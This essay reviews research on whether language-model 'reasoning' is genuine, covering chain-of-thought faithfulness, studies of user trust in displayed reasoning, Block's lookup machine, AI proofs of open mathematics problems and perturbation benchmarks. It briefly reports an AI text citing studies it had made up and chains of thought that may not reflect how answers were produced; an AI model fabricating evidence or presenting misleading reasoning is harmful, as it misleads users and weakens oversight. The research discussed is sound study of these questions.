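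They also cite their own experiments, in which small models trained on chains of thought from other problems still learned to give correct answers. (Separate experiments test whether a larger model's chain of thought matches its computation.) They accept that a chain of thought may sometimes read like sound reasoning, but think this may be accidental. They therefore advise users to check the answer itself, or have a program check it, rather than judge it by the chain of thought.

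Most people never see a model's raw chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary instead. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought as more comprehensible than the originals. But a label such as "Thinking" appears above a summary that may have played no part in producing the answer.

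### The case for keeping the words

Much of the defence of this language comes from its critics. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) accept that describing a system as "knowing" or "reasoning" can help people use it and decide which tasks to give it. They refer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, you will play better against a chess program if you assume that it wants your queen than if you try to follow its code.

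The word "reasoning" can help people predict how a reasoning model will behave. A user who thinks of the model as working through a problem will expect it to take longer and to do better on difficult mathematics, and she will usually be right. "It generates intermediate tokens" is more accurate, but most people couldn't predict anything from it.

Borrowed words have also been useful in science. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of "reward". Psychologists' work on how animals learn from rewards influenced learning algorithms for computers, and those algorithms later helped neuroscientists explain what certain brain cells do. Nobody had to believe that the computers enjoyed their rewards. Computers also have "memory", and few people expect a laptop to remember things the way a person does. On this view, people will learn what "reasoning" means for a machine, just as they learned what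 "memory" means, and the word is no more misleading than the others.

The strength of this defence depends on which predictions people make. They would be right to expect a system that "reasons" to do better on hard sums. They may be wrong to assume that the steps on their screen are how it got the answer, or that they can trust it about their medication because it reasons well about tax. Lack and colleagues call this last mistake the fallacy of composition, which is inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. With people, the inference is often reasonable, because someone who can think clearly about one subject can often do so about another. The word "reasoning" might therefore lead people to ask an AI for medical advice, whereas nobody asks a laptop for it because the laptop has "memory".

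### What laypeople attribute to AI

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked people which of 40 mental capacities they thought language models had. Questionnaires of this type ask, for example, whether a machine can have intentions, remember things or feel tired. As the title indicates, the answers depended partly on how the researchers had presented the models. This supports the critics' assumption that descriptions shape beliefs, although presenting a model as a companion is a much stronger hint than calling it a reasoning model.

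In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the logic of two texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI. Nobody told them which was which, but at least nine in ten guessed correctly. The AI's text scored lower on average. People who preferred the AI's text tended to praise the logical structure of AI writing in general, while those who preferred the human's text tended to find AI writing weak in logic.

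Cun and colleagues conclude that people's prior opinions of AI influenced their ratings. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because participants gave their opinions after rating the texts, and reading a weak text may have lowered their opinion of AI. The experiment also used only one pair of texts. A side result is more informative about what "logical" means to laypeople. Participants with no instruction in logical reasoning paid more attention to wording and their own feelings than those who had received some, and they often overlooked the argument. Some participants mistook smooth writing for logic, and some credited the AI's text with solid evidence because it cited studies, which the AI had made up.

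Neither study compares lay definitions of "reasoning" with expert ones, nor does the survey of researchers by Højer and colleagues. The critics may well be right that there is a gap, but they infer it from how people ordinarily use the word, and these surveys don't measure how wide it is.

### Which sentence mattered?

A reader who takes the chain of thought as a record of how the model got its answer still has to work out which parts of it mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can do this, using 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree.

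They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write chains of thought for 15 school word problems from GSM8K, which both models solved without error. They then split each chain into sentences and established which sentences influenced which. To find out whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier one, left everything else before the later sentence in place, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one. In symbols, let $T$ be the problem together with every sentence that comes before the target sentence $s_t$. Then

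$$s_t \text{ depends on } s_c \quad \text{if and only if} \quad M(T \setminus s_c) \not\approx s_t$$

where $T \setminus s_c$ is the same text without the earlier sentence $s_c$, $M$ is the sentence that the model writes next, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its most probable token, so the difference couldn't be due to chance in picking words. Another language model scored how similar the two versions were, from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or lower as a change and scores of 8 or higher as no change, and dropped the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

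Each participant answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each, they saw a problem and the chain of thought up to a target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if removed, and participants had to identify it. As a hint, they also saw how the changed target would begin.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to write about what it should find first. Another marked sentence seems the obvious choice because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

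On average, participants got 29% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, nor did frequent users of AI, and taking longer over a question didn't help. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since there was a bonus for high scores and people spent nearly a minute on a typical question. Pooling the answers helped only a little. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right 40% of the time (42% according to the paper's abstract).

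The average combines two very different scores, since participants got 38% right on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 21% on Qwen-3's. They could therefore follow DeepSeek-R1's chains to some extent, but did worse than chance on Qwen-3's, perhaps because they kept choosing sentences that looked important but weren't.

The test also has limits. Levy and colleagues note that they used only easy mathematics and two models, and tested one direct influence at a time. Deleting a sentence shows what the wording of the next sentence depends on, which isn't always what the answer depends on. If the sentence about the 60 metres is deleted, the model can still get the number from the problem, so the test shows no influence even if the model would normally have used that sentence. Deleting "let me break this down" may change how the model phrases its next sentence without changing the sum it does.

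Levy and colleagues also didn't give participants the same task with solutions written by people. Readers might be just as bad at guessing what a human author would have written next if she had left out a sentence. The experiment shows that educated readers can't predict, from reading alone, how a model's text depends on its earlier sentences, but not that they misunderstand its argument or would understand a person's notes better.

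### Does showing the chain of thought raise trust?

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, in which 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. In the second half of the experiment, they also knew how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which was the most important factor in the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this information.

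Participants who saw only the recommendation ended up agreeing with the AI 77.3% of the time in this second half. Those who also saw a short version of its reasoning agreed 81.3% of the time, and those who saw a long version 81.7%. People who saw the reasoning also made less use of information only they had. That information improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Both effects are modest.

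Chen and colleagues showed the words "AI is thinking" even to the group that saw no reasoning, so the difference between the groups came from the displayed reasoning and not from the word "thinking". This is evidence against displaying chains of thought in such settings, but we can't tell from it whether a different name for them would help.

Displayed "thinking" can make people trust a chatbot more even when it contains no reasoning. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people describe personal problems to a chatbot, which showed some of them its "thinking" for five seconds before giving advice. The researchers had a model write this text, which was a sentence or two about the chatbot's good intentions, such as relying on expert knowledge, rather than a real chain of thought. The advice was generated with the same instructions in every group. Participants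 who saw the statements about expertise rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, against 61.7 among those who saw no thinking, but they didn't rate it as significantly more competent. Statements about empathy made it seem warmer, and one participant said that the pause to think "made the conversation feel more real and human".

More trust isn't necessarily bad, since the answer may be right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore measured trust in right and wrong answers separately. They gave people who had finished high school eight problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam in science and mathematics, together with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of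 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Kambhampati and colleagues go further and cite the experiment as showing that people accepted more wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone. But in the table, people who saw the chain of thought accepted more of the right answers and almost exactly as many of the wrong ones as people who saw only the answer, so they judged better overall. The results for arguments written to defend the answer fit the concern about misplaced trust best, because acceptance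 rose for both right and wrong answers. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

The worry finds more support in what participants said about the explanations. Feeling that they had followed the AI's thinking made them confident but not accurate. When they found a chain of thought helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but their judgments were right in only 56% of those cases.

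A displayed chain of thought can still be useful to someone who checks it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in texts written by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. People picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time in a format that set out a plan and then carried it out. They also reported more errors that weren't there in the second format, though slightly more of them preferred it. The sample was small, and the researchers could plant fewer errors in some formats than in others. The result is compatible with that of Levy and colleagues, because a reader can find a wrong sum in a text without knowing how the text was produced.

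### From trust to deference

Lack and colleagues examine what happens when people stop checking AI answers. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. It starts from the observation that people don't rely on something just because they see it as a thinker. Other people are thinkers, and there are plenty you wouldn't ask to calculate a drug dose. You defer to someone when you also believe they know better than you do.

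Lack and colleagues argue that a chain of thought makes a system seem able to reason, and that machines' reputation for precision and objectivity makes it seem to reason better than people. Together, these impressions encourage users to replace their own judgment with the machine's, when they should add its answer to the evidence they already have. Lack and colleagues cite a study of an earlier kind of medical AI, in which the system's explanations contradicted known medical facts. Some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

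The experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this account, since people gave less weight to their own knowledge after seeing the AI's reasoning. But it doesn't confirm the account, because nobody measured whether those people saw the AI as a superior thinker or simply found the text persuasive. Lack and colleagues themselves describe the evidence of deference in general use as largely anecdotal.

Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for their reasons at all, and teaching users why. In medicine, they would rely on clinical studies instead, just as doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work because trials have shown that patients get better. Such studies would help a hospital choose a tool, but a doctor would still have to decide whether to believe a particular answer. For that decision, discouraging all requests for explanations may go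 too far, because in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who had read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

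## Can a correct answer be reached without reasoning?

Anyone who trusts a system because its answers are right is inferring the process from the output. Crowds in Berlin did this in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums by tapping his hoof. He was right so often, even when his owner was absent, that a commission of experts investigated and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see him. Hans had been watching for a slight movement that people unknowingly made when his taps reached the right number.

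Hans could answer arithmetic questions without knowing arithmetic, as long as somebody in front of him knew the answer. Pfungst showed this by using a questioner who didn't know it. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that also answers without reasoning, but whose lack of reasoning no question could reveal.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block supposes that the test lasts an hour. Only a limited number of different conversations can be typed in that time, so a very large team could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the listed conversations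 that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

This machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know how he does it.

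Block asks whether there is any thinking behind a system's words, but he doesn't require that thinking to be human-like. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to process information quite differently, and he says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He claims only that some processes, such as looking up every reply, rule out intelligence however well the system talks.

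Lawrence and Maasch apply the same idea to reasoning with "reasoning zombies", named after the imaginary creatures in philosophy that behave like conscious beings but experience nothing. They regard a perfect reasoning zombie, which would behave exactly like a reasoner in all circumstances, as purely theoretical. But they say that some AI systems are already imperfect reasoning zombies, whose behavior doesn't always match a reasoner's, and that experiments can often tell the two apart. If so, a system's output can help show whether it reasons, provided that someone asks questions that a zombie and a reasoner would answer differently, as Pfungst did with Hans.

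### Could anyone build it?

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He takes an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. His target is a definition, on which intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and a single counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as holding the test in Basic English, which has 850 words, but he admits that these only postpone the explosion.

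The reply succeeds against the definition, but it gives no reason to suspect that any real system works this way. Real systems have limited time and memory, and Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the study of how much of each a problem requires bears on the debate about machine minds. For example, there are about $10^{20}$ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so a system with room for a trillion stored sums would have only one in every hundred million of them. If it nearly always adds randomly chosen ten-digit numbers correctly, it can't be looking them all up and must be using some regularity in the sums. That regularity need not be column addition, and it may not work for eleven digits.

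Block considers adding a limit of this kind to the definition, so that a system counts as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an exponential growth in the resources it uses. He answers that this would concede his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside. That seems right. But it also means that anyone who knows a system's size can learn something about its inside from its behaviour. (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, goes further and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, is what shows that it lacks intelligence.)

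The other common reply is that people credit each other with reasoning on behaviour alone, as when they take a colleague's argument seriously without examining her brain. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would deserve as much credit as a human for knowing a language, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

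People judge each other's reasoning on more than behaviour. They assume that a colleague has the same kind of brain as they do, learned arithmetic in much the same way, and hasn't read every exam paper ever published. When one of these assumptions fails, they stop treating correct answers as evidence of reasoning. For example, a teacher who finds the answer key in a pupil's bag no longer takes the pupil's score as evidence that she can add. None of these assumptions holds for a language model, so its correct answers are weaker evidence of reasoning until someone has ruled out the other ways it could have reached them.

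### What ten right answers are worth

It is possible to calculate how much weaker. Suppose there are two hypotheses about how a model solves a certain kind of problem. On the first, it uses a general procedure that gets 95% of items right, including items that someone has altered so that familiar patterns no longer help. On the second, it uses a shortcut that gets 90% of ordinary items right but only 30% of altered ones. If the model gets $k$ of $n$ items right, the result favours the procedure over the shortcut by a factor of

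$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)^{n-k}$$

where $p$ is the procedure's chance of getting an item right and $q$ is the shortcut's. A factor below 1 favours the shortcut.

| Result | Ordinary items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 right | 1.06 | 3.2 |
| 10 out of 10 right | 1.7 | about 100,000 |
| 9 out of 10 right | 0.8 | about 2,300 |

A sceptic who starts out thinking the shortcut a thousand times more likely than the procedure should still think it almost 600 times more likely after seeing ten correct answers to ordinary problems. If the ten correct answers were instead to altered problems, she should think the procedure about a hundred times more likely. One correct answer to an altered problem should change her view as much as 21 correct answers to ordinary ones. A near-perfect benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the method if a shortcut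 would also have scored well, which is why researchers alter the problems.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once you know which method the model uses, its success on one item doesn't change its chance of success on the next. This is often false. If all ten alterations consist of changing the names in the problem, a shortcut that works with one new name probably works with the rest. In the extreme case, each method handles the alteration either every time or never, and the chance that it handles it is still 95% for the procedure and 30% for the shortcut. Ten correct answers, or even a thousand, would then favour the procedure by only 3.2 to 1. With five different kinds of alteration and two items of each kind, the factor would be about 320, so variety in the alterations can matter much more than the number of items.

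The odds also depend on which shortcut the sceptic has in mind. If it is a better one that gets 80% of altered items right, ten correct answers favour the procedure by less than 6 to 1. Even overwhelming odds would show only that the method is general, as a pocket calculator's is.

### Leaked questions and lucky answers

A model that has seen the test items and their answers in training can answer without a procedure or a shortcut. If it remembers them all, it gets every item right, while a model using the procedure has only a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten. A perfect score is therefore about 1.7 times as likely from memory as from the procedure. The same applies to altered items once they have been published and appear in the training text.

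Such leaks have happened with SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs that OpenAI stopped using. Lawrence and Maasch conclude that tests of reasoning should account for what a system already knew, because otherwise a system that doesn't reason can top a benchmark with enough training.

Even experts can mistake an answer that a model found for one it worked out. Live in the Future recounts how Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, pointed out that the model had found the solutions in published literature. The solutions were correct and finding them was useful, but they didn't show that the model could have worked them out itself.

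An answer can also be right by luck. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the digit that the top and bottom share correctly gets 1/4. Her rule also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so she would get full marks on a test of just these four fractions. On 12/24, it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Random guessing is much easier to rule out than a bad rule, because someone guessing on questions with four options gets ten in a row right only about once in a million attempts.

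### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence for reasoning comes from problems that were open when the model solved them. These problems had no known solution that could have leaked to the model, and a valid proof is much harder to guess than a correct number.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had settled the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. Put $n$ points on a flat sheet. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points gives $n - 1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Every point well inside a grid has twelve others at a distance of exactly five steps: four straight along the lines, and eight that lie three steps one way and four the other. Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, and all of these pairs are one unit apart. By choosing better distances as the grid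 grows, Erdős obtained about

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that every arrangement would have this limitation. OpenAI's model proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

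In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians who checked the proof present a shorter version and each add comments. One of them, Arul Shankar, explains how the proof extends what Erdős did. The points of a grid can be treated as numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more prime numbers within this one number system, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems.

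OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or given a program for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes translating recent proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It reports a 14,831-line version of this proof that assumes only two earlier theorems without proof.

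That autumn, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computation. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have $n$ switches and a list of conditions such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on", and you have to decide whether any setting of the switches meets them all. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis said that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain, the new method needs roughly

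$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The factor that multiplies $n$ in this exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed $c$. OpenAI published a Lean proof with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own paper, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs the same week.

These results rule out recall of a stored answer. In the unit distance case, most experts believed the opposite of what the model proved, so a system that repeated what it had read would have said that Erdős was right. But the model could have stored the ideas it used in the proof. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier papers by number theorists, some of which the model's write-up did not cite. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, observes that colleagues would assume a person who left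 out such references had come up with the ideas independently. They can't assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work.

Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the proofs. OpenAI argues that a long argument works only if the reasoning holds together from beginning to end. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a system gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, without going back to fix mistakes. The chance that the whole proof is sound is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000. If the system gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 82%. A system that regularly completes long proofs must therefore be extremely reliable at each step or good at catching its own mistakes, unless it makes a huge number of attempts and somebody picks out the successes.

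Published AI proofs do reflect some selection. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) noted in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it had received, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. Wood warns that a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Still, a system with a 1 in 28,000 chance of success would need about ten million attempts to produce 372 proofs. The failures are good evidence that the model is unreliable on open problems, as every mathematician is, but they don't suggest that its successes were accidents.

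### Did the model search like a mathematician?

Shankar calls the unit distance proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. He also read the model's chain of thought. The model tried many ideas from all over mathematics and quickly dropped most of them, but it worked through the details of the crucial one methodically. It mostly looked for a counterexample. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A mathematician's notes might read much the same. However, Quanta Magazine reports that the chain of thought OpenAI made public is a rewritten summary that two human experts produced with another model's help.

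The other mathematicians mostly point to differences. Bloom says that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know enough of a specialised part of number theory. Sawin explains why even someone who started with this approach might have given up. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one in the natural way gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems. He thought of moving to larger and larger ones, but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

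On this account, the model's advantage was patience and breadth of knowledge, not necessarily a different way of thinking. Wood believes that a group of experts with the right backgrounds would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Daniel Litt draws a sharper contrast between mathematicians, who pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, and AI, which has produced its best independent work by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

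Later searches look even less like the work of one mathematician and more like that of a research community. Quanta Magazine describes how OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound on a related quantity.

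*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper on a system of many cooperating agents, gives some idea of how such a search proceeds. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem without internet access, so the system could not look up OpenAI's proof, though it could still use anything in its training text. Over 15 rounds, it passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, and it arrived at the proof's central structure. People also keep a record of failures and use it to choose their next approach, but here the researchers had built that practice into the software around the model.

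Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal and also one of the nine, proposes a way to compare such searches. He measures the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take up $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because somebody without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible sequences of them. With 10 bits, that is about a thousand sequences, and with 40 bits it is about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks that a few hints would take an expert most of the way. The first would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one, from Sawin, would be to try a sequence of larger and larger number systems. He guesses that a related theorem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved with surprising new tools, would have needed many more.

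Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea, while a computer might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He doesn't say that the model got lucky. If it searched much less efficiently than people do, it would struggle with proofs that need long hints. Gowers saw no obvious sign of such inefficiency in its chain of thought, though he adds that a lot of further thought might lie behind each step it wrote down.

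The style of the proofs doesn't settle the matter either. Alon and colleagues were able to simplify the model's original argument considerably. But when people complained that OpenAI's October papers were badly written, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) replied in *Reading Messy Proofs* that early versions of human proofs are often just as bad. People, too, can follow a proof line by line without understanding why it works. Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a handwritten proof, but when his adviser asked him for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing".

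### "Like a human would" or approximate retrieval?

Sébastien Bubeck's claim that the model reasons "like a human would" was partly about tools. He told Quanta Magazine that people don't use Lean when they reason. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he was more modest about the proof's originality: "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

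Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models do something he calls approximate retrieval, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He told Quanta Magazine that a model's chain of thought works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words can help without describing a line of reasoning, as long as they make the model more likely to produce useful pieces of text like those in its training data, which it then combines into a plausible result. He thinks models do best in mathematics and programming because a program can check the results there, which gives training a clear signal.

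If the model follows a human-like procedure, it should do well on unfamiliar problems that an equally knowledgeable and patient expert could solve, and changing an important step in its chain of thought should change its answer. If Kambhampati is right, the model's success should instead depend heavily on how similar a problem is to its training examples. It should fail when a problem needs many more steps than those examples, and its chain of thought could contain nonsense without making the answer wrong.

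The unit distance proof fits both explanations. It combines known techniques, as approximate retrieval would predict, but mathematicians also combine known techniques, and Bubeck could say that the model simply did it very well. Scientific American reports that a later AI proof combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects many more "hard" problems to turn out to have easy solutions, partly because a reputation for difficulty keeps people away.

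Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval can't be tested until someone specifies in advance how far a proof must be from the published literature to count against it. The model applied tools from one part of number theory to a geometry question that hardly anyone thought those tools could answer. If that counts as retrieval, so does much of what mathematicians do. Bubeck's claim has a similar problem until he says in what respect the model is like a human.

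A proof that needed an entirely new theory would be harder to explain as retrieval. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022, he thought it would be a long time before an AI could even fill in the details of his proofs. He still believes that AI won't come up with the new techniques needed for P versus NP on its own. That problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Gowers, by contrast, predicted in May 2026 that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss afterwards as easier than expected. If Gowers is right, approximate retrieval will become harder to defend as an explanation, but many AI agents working together could still find such proofs by a route that no mathematician would take.

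## Do correct answers survive when the problem is changed?

If reasoning models work by approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati suspects, their accuracy should fall when a problem looks less like their training examples, even if it is no harder. Researchers test this by changing a problem that a model can solve, without changing its logic, and checking whether the model still solves it. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial systems. We can also learn much more from success on altered problems than from success on ordinary ones, as the calculation with ten right answers showed.

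Some researchers change only the surface of a problem, such as its names and numbers, which shouldn't matter to a model with a general procedure. Others change a premise so that the right answer also changes, but anyone who understands the procedure can still work it out. Still others make the problem longer without changing the rule for solving it. Failures on longer problems are the hardest to interpret, because even a solver who knows the rule has more chances to make a mistake.

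### Base nine and small kiwis

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 study by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changed the premises of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base nine, where you carry when a column reaches nine. In base nine, 36 + 58 is 105: 6 + 8 is one nine and five left over, so you write 5 and carry 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is nine, which is written 10. GPT-4 and the other models tested did much worse at this than at ordinary addition. They had learned something about adding, but part of their skill depended on working in base ten.

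A year later, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, for which they varied the names and numbers in 100 of the GSM8K school problems. They also added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

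A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model lacks the method. A pupil who knows how to multiply but makes careless mistakes will do worse on 47 × 86 than on 4 × 8. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic to see whether the drops were statistically significant and whether models were sensitive to larger numbers in the new versions.

Newer models handle these school problems much better, though progress has been uneven. *MathRobust-LV* (October 2025) found that every model it tested on GSM-Symbolic still lost some accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* (August 2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models mostly handled changes of wording and format. However, the problems had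 been public for years by then, so the models may have seen them or similar ones in training.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses harder material, the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and alters the presentation of their text in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Two smaller open-weight models lost 53% and 47%. GPT-5.4's small drop is good evidence that its success doesn't depend on the usual layout. Claude's result is harder to interpret. It may have failed because it can't do the mathematics without familiar cues, or because it couldn't decipher jumbled questions that it could otherwise answer.

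### Four puzzles that can grow

The most disputed experiment of this kind made problems longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Apple, gave models four puzzles and increased their size step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
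| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for $n = 3$ |
| Blocks World | Restack $n$ blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

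The main comparison was between reasoning models and ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, using up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

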